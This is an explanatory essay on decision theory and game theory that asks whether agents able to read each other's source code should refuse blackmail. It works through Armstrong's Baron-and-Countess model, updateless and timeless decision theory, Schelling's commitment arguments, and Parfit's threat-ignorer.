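# Whether agents that know each other's source code can avoid giving in to blackmail

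## The blackmail game and what it means to read another agent's code

Blackmail is a demand for payment backed by a threat. In ordinary speech, the threat is to expose a secret, while extortion covers any threat made to get something from someone. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion*, a reference page on an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, makes this distinction and notes that people often discuss the two together. For decision theory and game theory, the important features are that one agent (the threatener) threatens harm unless another agent (the target) pays, and that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off too. Whether the threat involves a secret hardly matters.

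Threats of that kind are hard to believe, because once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener and gain it nothing. Between people, reputation, anger or a third party with instructions tends to make such threats credible. If two programs can read each other's source code before they act, the threatener's code can show that it will carry out the threat. But the target's code can show that it will not pay, and the threatener may then have no reason to make the threat. Theorists disagree about which of the two commitments should prevail.

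### The Baron and the Countess

A small example from Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) is enough to show the disagreement. It writes up a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. The Baron threatens to make it public unless the Countess pays him, though publicity would be as bad for him as for her.

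| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |
| Baron reveals | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |

The first number in each pair is the Baron's utility, a numerical measure of how good the outcome is for him, and the second is the Countess's. These numbers depend only on payment, which moves 10 units from her to him, and exposure, which takes 100 from each of them.

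Whether or not the Countess pays, the Baron does better by 100 if he keeps quiet than if he reveals the affair. He gains nothing from revenge or from selling the story, so the threat is worth making only if it changes what she does. Suppose he has committed to revealing the affair if she doesn't pay. He then gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she doesn't, so he must be more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that she will pay before threatening her is better than saying nothing. His decision therefore depends on what she would do if he threatened her.

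Her incentives look different before and after the threat. If she takes exposure as the certain result of not paying, she compares −10 with −100, and Armstrong derives from this that she pays. But she would most prefer (0, 0), where the Baron never raises the matter.

### Commitments, policies and two ways of choosing

A *precommitment* is an act that binds an agent in advance to something it might later prefer not to do. The Baron needs one because, after a refusal, he would rather drop his threat than carry it out. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, uses the standard example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other knows that driver can no longer swerve.

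A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face. With two possible acts by the Countess and two possible replies, the Baron has four policies. He can keep quiet whatever she does, or tell all whatever she does. He can reveal only if she doesn't pay, which is the blackmail policy. Or he can reveal only if she does pay, a perverse rule that Armstrong labels "anti-blackmail". When the players are programs that read each other's code, a policy must also specify what to do against every program the agent might face.

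*Causal decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, taking whatever has already been settled as fixed. An agent that follows it asks, roughly, "which physical act of mine would cause the best outcome?" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a mechanical way to answer this. The agent draws the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cuts the arrows that run into its own action, sets the action by hand, and traces the effects forward. This leaves everything upstream of the action unchanged. So if the Baron bound himself yesterday, a Countess who follows this theory treats that as given when she acts today. The same goes for any prediction he made about her yesterday, even a perfect one.

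An agent using *updateless choice* follows the policy that would have been best before it learned which situation it is in. The idea goes back to Wei Dai (2009). *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates it with a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov called counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent with a policy of giving ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent with a policy of refusing ends with $100 either way. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100 even after the coin has landed heads, when doing so only loses money.

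*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which compares decision theories in one graphical framework, separates this idea into two steps. The agent has to choose a whole decision rule instead of a single act, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. The first step does not work without the second. If the Countess chooses a complete policy while taking into account that this Baron is already bound, she is back to comparing −10 with −100. An updateless Countess chooses the rule for answering threats that she would have expected to serve her best before she knew what sort of Baron she would meet.

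Updateless choice therefore achieves much of what precommitment does, without the agent having to commit separately for each occasion. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on agents that hurry to commit before their rivals do, compares going updateless to making many commitments at once.

### What the source code adds

A human Baron has to guess at the Countess's character from her past behavior, and he has little evidence if she has never been blackmailed. If he could read her source code, he could see directly how she would respond to blackmail.

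Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a simple definition of a game between agents with readable code. Each agent is a program that takes the text of the other agent's program as its only input and returns an action. Running each program on the other's text gives the outcome, and neither program has to wait for the other to move. A program may ignore its input, like their CooperateBot, which always returns "cooperate". It may also analyze the text, for instance by searching for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it.

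Designers choose which programs to submit, and the programs then act. The designers' contest is called a *program game*, and a set of programs is a *program equilibrium* if no designer can gain by switching only their own program. When a Countess in this setting "decides" never to pay, her designer may have made that decision long ago, or her program may calculate it on the spot. Either way, the Baron's program finds that her program responds to a threat by refusing.

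The main thing code adds is a view of an agent's disposition, meaning what it would do, including in situations that never come about. The Baron's program can run the Countess's program as if she had been threatened and check its output before deciding whether to threaten her. If the output is a refusal and he therefore makes no threat, her disposition to refuse has affected the outcome even though she never had to refuse. She can likewise run his program to find out whether he would reveal the affair, and whether he would have threatened a Countess with a different disposition.

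Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of this kind with larger sums. An AI researcher gets hold of the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can predict from the code exactly how the agent will react. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the agent can prevent the crash only by wiring him $100 million within a day. He is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. His decision therefore depends on what the agent would do if the virus were already released.

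If the Baron's program works by running the Countess's, and hers works by running his, the two can call each other forever without either acting. To prevent this, at least one program needs a point at which it stops running the other. Armstrong wrote pseudocode for his pair and warned that the programs may get stuck in infinite loops as written and may do badly against opponents in general.

### Having a disposition and proving it

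All of this assumes that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Outside the model, an agent that would refuse blackmail can still fail to convince a blackmailer of this.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, brings the point out with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and plays either D or No-D. Column moves second and plays either U or No-U. The payoffs, with Row's first, are these:

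| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | (4, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Row plays D | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays D, so they end at (2, 2), although both would prefer (4, 3). Column would gain by committing to No-U, but the commitment must both make Column play No-U and let Row know that Column will. If Row doesn't know, Row still plays D and Column gets 1, the worst possible result. Column therefore can't rely on a private resolution, which would have been enough for Ulysses with the Sirens because he only had to constrain his own later self.

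The Countess is in Column's position. Suppose she has sincerely resolved never to pay, but the Baron believes she would. He binds himself and makes his threat, she refuses, and the payoffs are (−100, −100). She ends up 90 worse off than if she had paid, and her resolve did not deter him. Dai makes the general point in the discussion under his post: if an agent cannot give trustworthy evidence that it has rewritten itself, others must treat it as if it hadn't. Yudkowsky objected that people already guess at the output of one another's "code" whenever they work out what a sensible agent would do, so they can partly infer an agent's disposition even without a formal proof.

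Transparency is then a matter of degree. Soares and Fallenstein stress that prediction does not have to be perfect to matter, and give the example of programmers who can predict their own system's choice with 90% accuracy. That is slightly too low for a Baron who has to bind himself before he hears her answer. If he is 90% confident that she will pay, he expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from the threat, compared with 0 from staying silent.

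Critch and colleagues assume that every agent in the program game carries a valid copy of its own source, so the problem of proving it doesn't arise. Real agents might find that hard to arrange. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, early AI safety discussions often used talk of systems checking each other's source code as shorthand for mutual transparency in general, and systems trained at large scale may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even an agent that has rebuilt itself to be readable could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand, where someone inspecting its code would not look. The simplest version of the blackmail problem avoids these difficulties by assuming that each side can read the other perfectly.

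### Five programs

Two threateners and three targets are enough to show where the difficulty lies.

The *stubborn threatener* doesn't need the target's code, because it threatens every target and reveals the affair if the target doesn't pay. The *responsive threatener* first checks how the target would respond to its threat, and makes the threat only if the target would pay.

Among the targets, the *payer* pays any threatener, the *refuser* pays none, and the *selective payer* pays stubborn threateners but refuses responsive ones. A commenter under *The Blackmail Equation* proposed a program similar to the selective payer, with an added condition on how the threatener became stubborn.

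The selective payer has to tell the two threateners apart. One way is to run the threatener's program on the refuser's source code. If the program threatens even the refuser, it is stubborn, and the selective payer pays. Otherwise, the selective payer refuses. This test also avoids the infinite loop. When a responsive threatener meets a selective payer, it runs the selective payer to see whether it would pay. The selective payer then runs the responsive threatener against a refuser, and the responsive threatener runs the refuser. The refuser refuses without reading any code, so the chain of simulations ends there. The responsive threatener finds that the selective payer would refuse, so it makes no threat.

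With the Baron's payoff first again, the six pairings come out as follows.

| | Payer | Refuser | Selective payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive threatener | (10, −10) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Stubborn threatener | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) | (10, −10) |

The payer loses 10 against either kind of threatener. The refuser loses nothing against a responsive threatener, which never threatens it, but loses 100 against a stubborn one, which also loses 100. The selective payer does at least as well as the other two in both rows, so it looks like the program to submit against a threatener whose program is already fixed.

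But the threatener's designer can read the columns too. A stubborn program gets −100 against a refuser and 10 against a selective payer, while a responsive program gets 0 against either, so the better choice depends on the target. When the target's designer picks a column, is she only choosing the best reply to a threatener that will be the same whatever she picks, or is she also determining which threatener she will meet?

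## The case for paying once the other side is committed

A Countess who faces a stubborn threatener loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. People who think she should pay say that only this comparison matters at that point. They can also explain why a threatener would want to be stubborn, using an argument much older than the debate about programs.

### Gaining by giving up options

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book by the economist Thomas Schelling on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argues that negotiators can gain by visibly removing their own options, because someone who is free to give way can be pressed into doing so. In the book's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid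 and military negotiations.

Readers of the book often explain this with a story about two people who parachute into unknown mountains, each with a map and a radio, and have to find each other. If one radio can send but not receive, its owner can announce a position, explain the fault and wait there. The other parachutist can't argue for meeting halfway, because the owner wouldn't hear it, and so has to do all the walking. A parachutist would therefore benefit from breaking their own receiver on purpose. A shop gets a similar advantage when it employs a cashier who has no authority to haggle.

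Threats need this kind of self-restriction more than most bargaining moves do. In an example from Schelling's book, one driver parks across a road, leaving a second driver to decide whether to collide. If the second driver threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, that driver still has to decide whether to collide, and would rather not. The threat works only if the second driver first ensures that the collision will happen unless the parked car moves. The Baron would also rather not carry out his threat, so he too has to commit to it first.

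Targets can bind themselves too. According to the book, a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims by giving them a good reason not to pay. But the penalty has to be in place before the threat. If the Countess binds herself to refuse after the Baron has already bound himself, she only makes the outcome (−100, −100) certain.

### Proving the commitment first

Wei Dai applied this to readable code in 2009. Suppose an artificial agent can prove its source code to another, and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof. Dai argued that the first agent should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair agreement in its own favor, then prove that it has done so. If it does this first, the other agent has no choice but to accept.

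Suppose two programs can share 100 units if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. One program rewrites itself to reject everything except 99 for itself and 1 for the other, and proves that it has done so. The other program must now choose between 1 and 0. If it could plausibly claim that the proof never arrived, the proof would give the committed program no leverage.

The argument assumes that the receiving program treats the proven commitment as fixed and chooses its best response, as causal decision theory recommends. Dai said at the time that he would stay with that theory until Yudkowsky published an alternative he could examine. Yudkowsky replied that the tactic fails if the committing agent already knows that most others would reject the unfair deal even if doing so left them worse off, which is the main argument for refusing.

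Dai then distinguished two ways an agent can prove what its source code is, and described each as a trustworthy device. In a *one-sided* proof (he called it "unilateral"), the prover gives the device a text, and the device passes it to the receiver with a 1 if it is the prover's source code and a 0 if it isn't. In a *consensual* proof, the prover and the receiver each give the device a text, and it sends both of them a 1 only if the two texts match and are the prover's source code. Because a consensual proof requires the receiver to take part, an agent can't use it to force proof of an unfair commitment on someone who doesn't want it.

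Dai drew the distinction while discussing Freaky Fairness, a scheme meant to let agents that follow causal decision theory turn any game into a cooperative one by proving their code to each other. He concluded that the scheme works only if consensual proof is possible and one-sided proof is not. If one-sided proof were possible, an agent would do better to skip the scheme and prove an unfair commitment.

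The scheme's author objected that consensual proof can also fail, because one side could arrange to be away when the confirming 1 arrives, and the two would then disagree about whether they had a deal. Dai proposed that the programs exchange a long series of random confirmations, and that each program trust the other only if enough confirmations arrive before a deadline. A cheater would have to cut the connection at exactly the right moment, and the chance of guessing that moment approaches zero as the series gets longer.

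In the blackmail game with fully readable programs, the Countess sees the Baron's code whether she wants to or not, so he has the one-sided proof that Dai's argument needs. She has it too, because he sees her code. Dai's argument favors whichever of them is first, but it isn't obvious what "first" means when each program can predict the other.

### The Baron's calculation

*The Blackmail Equation* has the Baron choose first. Armstrong's Baron avoids an endless loop of mutual modeling by assuming that the Countess would know whichever policy he adopted. He works out her best reply to each of his four policies and compares the results.

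| Baron's policy | Her utility if she pays | Her utility if she doesn't | Her best reply | Outcome (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: reveal only if she doesn't pay | −10 | −100 | Pay | (10, −10) |
| Anti-blackmail: reveal only if she pays | −110 | 0 | Don't pay | (0, 0) |
| Tell regardless | −110 | −100 | Don't pay | (−100, −100) |
| Silent regardless | −10 | 0 | Don't pay | (0, 0) |

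Blackmail is the only policy that gets him more than 0, so he adopts it, and she pays.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on an asymmetry in how the two reason. The Countess treats the Baron's policy as fixed, while he treats her decision as a response to his policy, which he can influence by choosing differently. If the roles were reversed and he took "she never pays" as fixed, he would look only at the column for not paying. His best result there is 0, which he gets by keeping quiet, and she would lose nothing.

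Armstrong's pseudocode shows the asymmetry. The Baron's program first checks the Countess's code to see whether she would accept his behavior as fixed. If she would, it runs her program once for each of his four policies and picks the one with the best outcome for him. It has no instructions for the case where she wouldn't. The Countess's program looks for the Baron's policy in its stored information about the world, or runs his program until it finds the policy. It then takes that policy as given, compares paying with not paying, and picks the better option.

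In terms of the five programs, then, this is a responsive threatener meeting a payer.

One commenter complained that the model assumes away the hardest part of the subject, how anyone makes such a commitment credible. Readable code partly addresses this, but Armstrong does list among the blackmail's requirements that the Baron can bind himself and that the Countess believes he has done so.

### Why she might be right to take his policy as fixed

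If the Baron really has bound himself, his policy is a fixed fact that refusing today won't change. An agent that ignores such facts will do badly in ordinary life. As *The Commitment Races problem* describes, agents that choose by expected consequences adapt to their current incentives, however those incentives arose. They therefore predictably give in to credible threats, unless they care enough about the effect on their reputation.

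Reputation matters a lot in everyday cases. In the essay's example, a child refuses to give a bully lunch money because paying once would invite much more bullying later. The child can refuse even while considering only consequences. The case for paying is strongest when the stakes are high and no later threatener will learn what happened, because the target then has nothing to weigh against the immediate loss from refusing.

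Defenders of paying can accept the objection that the Countess would have been better off as a known refuser. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes as standard the view that an agent would be better off being irrational in some cases, including blackmail. On this view, the Baron rewards known refusers by leaving them alone, but a Countess who isn't one and has already received the threat can't get that reward by refusing now. She can regret her character, or take a pill tomorrow that makes her a refuser, and still be right to pay today.

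This argument is strong if her refusal comes too late to affect whether he threatens her. It is weaker against a responsive threatener, who made the threat only because he had calculated that she would pay. Treating his policy as fixed then ignores that he arrived at it by calculating the decision she is now making.

### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's advantage *superior epistemic vantage*. The Baron has it when he can choose a policy that depends on the Countess's decision, while she must take his policy as given when she decides, and both of them know this. She need not be ignorant or have few physical options. Armstrong adds in a footnote that she may wonder what would happen if the Baron chose differently, as long as both know that such thoughts will never affect her decision. She may even have a dozen other options, as long as both know she can't use them.

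As one commenter noticed, "epistemic" is an odd word for the Baron's advantage. In the formal model each of them predicts the other correctly, so the Baron knows nothing that would help her if she learned it. His advantage comes from which of them adapts to the other.

Two agents can't both have this vantage over each other. Suppose the Baron's policy is to tell if she doesn't pay or if she tries to stop the blackmail, and hers is never to pay a blackmailer. The Baron has the vantage only if she takes his policy as fixed, and she has it only if he takes hers as fixed. If both had it, each would have to be right in assuming that the other isn't adjusting a policy in response, even though both were. Armstrong first argued that the two programs would run forever, but he replaced this argument because it applied only to certain naive programs.

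A third person can still set a policy that the Baron has to respond to. The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, might announce that he will shoot the Baron if he chooses blackmail or reveals the affair regardless, and will leave him alone if he chooses either of the other two policies. If the Baron takes this as fixed, both remaining policies give him 0 and the Countess is safe. A commenter thought the Archduke didn't even need the Baron to treat his policy as fixed. He only has to make exposure unacceptable to the Baron and let both parties know it. The Countess then knows that the Baron won't reveal the affair, so she has no reason to pay.

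Armstrong compares the Baron to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a smaller sum. A reliable predictor has put a million pounds in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor's act depends on the agent's choice, but the agent can't adopt a policy such as "take both boxes if the predictor follows this rule, and one box if it doesn't". Like the Countess, the agent has to accept the rule and choose.

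The comparison also shows that the case for paying doesn't depend on causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist treats both the predictor's rule and the contents of the closed box as fixed, and so takes both boxes. Someone who takes only the closed box thinks its contents depend on their choice, but can still treat the rule as fixed. If they also treat the Baron's policy as fixed, they will pay him.

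### Threats of any size

If the Countess is certain to pay, the Baron never has to carry out his threat, so it doesn't matter to him how much carrying it out would hurt. In *The Blackmail Equation*, he adds that he will sell his children into slavery, burn down his palace and boil himself in tar. He could make any threat he can bind himself to carry out, even switching on a hostile artificial intelligence.

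Let *p* be the probability that the Countess pays and *L* the Baron's loss if he has to carry out the threat. Threatening her is worth 10*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) to him, which is better than the 0 he gets from silence only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + 10). The 91% he needed with *L* = 100 rises to 99% with *L* = 1,000 and to 99.999% with *L* = 1,000,000. If she is certain to pay, the threat is worth 10 to him however large *L* is, but even a slight doubt makes the most extreme threats worse for him than silence.

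Reliable payment also affects the price. The Countess prefers paying to exposure at any price below 100, and Armstrong's example simply sets it at 10. One commenter supposed that the Baron would demand everything she was willing to give, but then noted that exposure threatens him just as much. Suppose each has 100 units and would give up all but 20 to keep the affair secret. The Baron demands 80, which leaves him with 180 and her with 20. She then blackmails him for 160, which leaves him with 20 and her with 180. He can demand the 160 back, and the exchange can repeat indefinitely. Armstrong's model leaves this out because it has only one round, in which only the Baron can make a threat.

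### Which Countess the model describes

An early version of the post said that the Countess could not raise herself to a superior vantage and escape. Yudkowsky, whose model it was, objected in the comments that the workshop had reached no such conclusion. In his view, the model shows only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed". The Baron wins if he has the superior vantage, but nothing guarantees that he can get it. The Countess might decide not to pay, whatever he does. Yudkowsky added that if the Baron's program then fails to settle on an answer, that isn't really her problem.

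Armstrong accepted that he had oversimplified and that his conditions were the ones under which blackmail works. But he still defended the narrower claim that a Countess who already treats the Baron's actions as fixed can't stop doing so when the threat arrives, because if she could stop, she was never treating them as fixed.

Another commenter thought that only a Countess with a defective decision algorithm would end up in that position. The reply was that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably responded to offers but not to threats, so every algorithm anyone could design at the time would count as defective. That may well have been true in 2010, but it gives a designer who can choose between an agent that pays and one that refuses no reason to build the one that pays.

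## The case for refusing even a committed threatener

The argument for refusing is that the Baron commits to his threat only because he has read in the Countess's code that she will pay. If her policy is to refuse, he gains nothing by committing, so refusing is her best policy. An agent with that policy refuses even when a threat does arrive and the threatener shows her a commitment that looks complete.

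Most of the disagreement is about the last step, because people who would pay can accept all the others.

### The Countess's calculation

Armstrong's Baron went through his four policies, worked out the Countess's best reply to each, and chose the policy that left him best off. The Countess can do the same. She also has four policies, because she can pay or not pay a Baron who has adopted the blackmail policy, and pay or not pay one who hasn't.

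| Countess's policy | Baron's best reply | Outcome (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only if he blackmails | Blackmail | (10, −10) |
| Pay whatever he does | Blackmail or silence | (10, −10) |
| Pay only if he doesn't blackmail | Silence | (10, −10) |
| Never pay | Silence | (0, 0) |

Refusal is the only policy that costs her nothing, just as blackmail was the only one that gained him anything.

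In a comment under Armstrong's post, *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted*, a reader asked whether anything prevents her from modeling the Baron this way except the model's assumption that she doesn't. The payoffs don't prevent it, so they alone can't determine which of the two adapts to the other. But supporters of refusal also have an argument that doesn't require the Countess to have calculated first.

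### One computation in two places

Yudkowsky sketched the theory behind this argument in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Under *timeless decision theory*, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs.

He explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. An observer may know exactly how both machines started and still not know the answer. If the observer then sees 56,088 on the Mars display, they can conclude that the Venus display shows 56,088 too, before light could have traveled between the planets. The machines agree because they are doing the same multiplication, without either affecting the other.

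If the Baron forecasts the Countess's reply by running her program on the same input she will receive, his forecast must match her reply. When she considers refusing, she should therefore count the effects of a refusal in both places, and a refusal in his forecast makes the threat unprofitable. Causal decision theory leaves out the effect through the forecast because it holds the forecast fixed at "pay" and varies only her reply.

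In the comments, Yudkowsky applied the idea to threats, writing that an agent shouldn't respond to most of them, because responding gives opponents a reason to make them. It should respond to offers it wants others to keep making. In his extreme case, an opponent has committed to destroying the universe, itself included, unless it gets a ransom, and to ignoring whatever the target decides. He wrote that the target should decide in advance that "you'll call their bet and die with them". If an opponent instead offers silver for gold at a rate that benefits both, the agent should decide in advance to trade. Following this advice requires a way to tell such threats from such offers, and *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that this is most of the difficulty in applying the rule "don't respond to blackmail".

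Yudkowsky argued that an opponent can't assume how a target will respond. A Baron who reasons "if I bind myself, she will pay" is assuming something about her program, which could respond differently.

He was less confident about this than the example suggests. He called the issues scary and said that, on his present understanding, he wouldn't try some related ideas about getting away with one-sided commitments in real life. He also said that threats of mutual destruction might become more likely as agents got better at proving their source code to each other. Dai asked how that would happen. Dai understood Nesov to hold that such threats don't work against updateless agents, but wasn't yet sure of it himself.

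### Who wrote the stubborn program

The selective payer pays a stubborn threatener because the threatener's program will behave the same way whatever the target does. Dai raised a similar difficulty for timeless decision theory with a game in which players benefit from submitting a program that ignores everyone else.

You submit a program to join two timeless programs, which can read your program's code. Two of the three then play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If your program follows causal decision theory, it always defects. Each timeless program has a half chance of facing your program and a half chance of facing the other timeless program, which will make the same choice it does. It therefore averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 ×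 0 = 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Your program gets 6 when it plays, whereas a timeless program in its place would have got 5.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the timeless programs decided to defect whenever someone submitted a causal program. The timeless programs would then get 1 instead of an average of 2.5, but the causal program would also get 1, and its submitter would do better to submit a timeless program and get 5. An agent that refuses blackmail likewise accepts a worse result in one case so that nobody has a reason to bring that case about. Dai replied that the game then had at least two equilibria, and asked how anyone was supposed to choose between them. Yudkowsky had no general answer, and counted the question of who acts first among his theory's open problems.

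He did have a reply to the idea that an unresponsive program automatically gets its way. He compared such a program to a piece of cardboard with "D", for defect, written on it. If the cardboard has no author, nobody can influence it. But if someone chose to write "D" because they expected the other players to cooperate anyway, those players' dispositions influenced what was written. Similarly, if a designer submits a stubborn threatener because its target, the Countess, pays stubborn threateners, her disposition influences the decision to submit it, even though nothing in the program's code depends on her.

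Designers can try to hide this by submitting a program that looks unplanned. Another commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replied that others can still infer a plot even if the program looks innocent. If enough designers try it, readers will distrust even the programs that really were unplanned.

The cardboard argument applies only to threateners whose stubbornness depends at least partly on how targets respond. A threatener that would be stubborn regardless will threaten the refuser too, and she will lose 100.

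### What a policy of paying brings about

An agent that gives in helps to create the threats it faces. If she would pay, blackmailing her is profitable for the Baron and for anyone else who can read her code and harm her. Later threateners who can read her code can see that she would pay, even if they never hear about earlier payments. This weakens the argument that paying is safest when no later threatener will learn of it. Ten threateners who each demand 10 would cost her as much as the exposure she was paying to avoid.

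If an agent gives in only to stubborn threateners, designers have a reason to build stubborn ones, since other kinds get nothing from it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which a driver who always adapts to what the other has done will swerve every time the other throws out the steering wheel. Dai had suggested that an agent with too little computing power to simulate its opponent might gain the same advantage, since it has no prediction to adapt to. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if agents ended up competing to be stupider.

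The argument for giving in also lets a threatener demand anything less costly than the harm it threatens, and the threatener can choose that harm. Yudkowsky later used the name "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma" for a game in which each player has a third move, besides cooperating and defecting, that destroys both. If this move gives both players −100 and the other payoffs are Dai's, one player can demand that the other cooperate while it defects. A player that gives in to threats will accept 0 instead of the 5 it would have gotten from mutual cooperation, because 0 is better than −100. If the game also allowed payments, the threatener could demand nearly 100 more, or nearly 1,000 more if destruction gave each player −1,000.

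Neither player ever wants to use the third move, so its existence makes no difference if both refuse threats. If both give in, the outcome depends entirely on which one manages to make the threat, even though both have the same move.

Finally, a Countess who pays has reason to wish she ran a different program. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against her decision theory. He wants a theory to be *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent that uses it and can rewrite itself would see no reason to switch to another. He regards precommitment as a burdensome second-best option for agents whose theory lacks this property.

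The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) draws a more modest conclusion. He argues that even a perfectly rational agent can gain from being able to lower its own utility, because it can set up a punishment for itself that makes giving in unattractive. Suppose the Countess arranges a penalty that she suffers only if she pays. She then loses 10 plus the penalty if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so with any penalty above 90 she will prefer to refuse even after the threat arrives. If the Baron can see this, he makes no threat and she never suffers the penalty. The penalty works like the legal one for paying blackmail in Schelling's book, except that she imposes it on herself. One of Pruss's readers suggested that the guilt people feel when they break a commitment already plays a similar role.

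Pruss's device lets the Countess keep choosing the act with the best effects, and changes what those effects are. But she has to set it up before the Baron reads her code. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described a strange result of this limit. Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself at 7:00 a.m. and expects to face predictors who have read its code. It will adopt the timeless rule for predictors who read the code after 7:00, because its rewriting can still affect what they find, but it will keep the old rule for a predictor who read the code at 6:59. A Countess who rewrote herself this way would refuse a Baron who read her code at 7:01 and pay one who read it at 6:59, even if both had forecast her reply perfectly and made the same demand.

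### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a work of moral philosophy, contains a story that supports becoming a refuser but not the act of refusing. Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a *threat-fulfiller*, who carries out threats even when doing so is worse for him. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The only limit on his demands is that he must leave his slave a life worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number.

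The slave can escape by visibly becoming a *threat-ignorer* (a refuser). Any further threat would then probably get the master killed and gain him nothing, so he has good reason to stop making threats. Parfit agrees that the slave would be rational to make this change, and even to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational.

Then the master forgets that the other man now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses and both die. Parfit judges the refusal irrational because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for no one. On Parfit's view, it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if acting on it is irrational.

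The master made the threat only because he had forgotten that the man was a threat-ignorer, so the man's refusal couldn't have deterred it. A defender of refusal can answer that becoming a threat-ignorer ends the man's slavery only if he really would refuse in such a case, and that he had to accept the risk of this accident to gain his freedom. Parfit can accept both points, since they concern whether to become a threat-ignorer, and he already agrees that the slave should.

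### Refusing once the threat has arrived

Schwarz makes a similar objection to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017 as a successor to timeless decision theory. In his example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion Donald committed and is considering blackmailing him. If he refuses and exposes her, his indiscretion also comes out, and both suffer. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse.

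Schwarz objects to this with a case in which exposure would ruin the victim and a single payment of one dollar would prevent it. He thinks the victim should obviously pay. The victim has already received the threat and can no longer avoid being blackmailed, even if a person who never paid would probably not have received it.

The reply relies on the functional theory, under which an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. The agent counts every place where that output makes a difference, including the blackmailer's forecast. If the blackmailer forecasts perfectly and threatens only people who would pay, nobody who receives the threat refuses it. The ruin that Schwarz compares with losing a dollar therefore can't happen, and the victim's real alternatives are to lose a dollar or never to receive the threat.

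This sounds like an attempt to change the past. Yudkowsky defends the same reasoning in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he foresees that they will pay him once they arrive. By then, the passenger gains nothing by paying. A timeless agent pays anyway, even though it can see that it is already in town, because it calculates that if its output had been to refuse, the driver would have left it in the desert. In the same way, a Countess who already has the Baron's letter can calculate that if her output were to refuse, he wouldn't have sent it.

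She doesn't have to suspect that she is a simulation inside the Baron's forecast. Yudkowsky says the predictor in Newcomb's problem may reason about the agent abstractly, without running a copy detailed enough to have the agent's experiences. The agent can then be sure that it is real and still expect the predictor to have foreseen its choice.

If the threatener sometimes mispredicts what a target will do, refusing can ruin the target. Let *e* be the probability that the threatener mistakes a payer for a refuser or a refuser for a payer. A payer is threatened with probability 1 − *e* and then loses the price *p*, while a refuser is threatened with probability *e* and then suffers the harm *L*. Refusing is the better policy if *eL* < (1 − *e*)*p*, which simplifies to *e* < *p*/(*L* + *p*).

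For the Countess, this limit is 10/110, or about 9%. For Schwarz's victim, with ruin valued at a million dollars, it is about one in a million. So unless the blackmailer is almost never wrong, comparing policies also favors paying the dollar. Schwarz's example is persuasive largely because the price is tiny, which also makes refusal a bad policy against any ordinary blackmailer.

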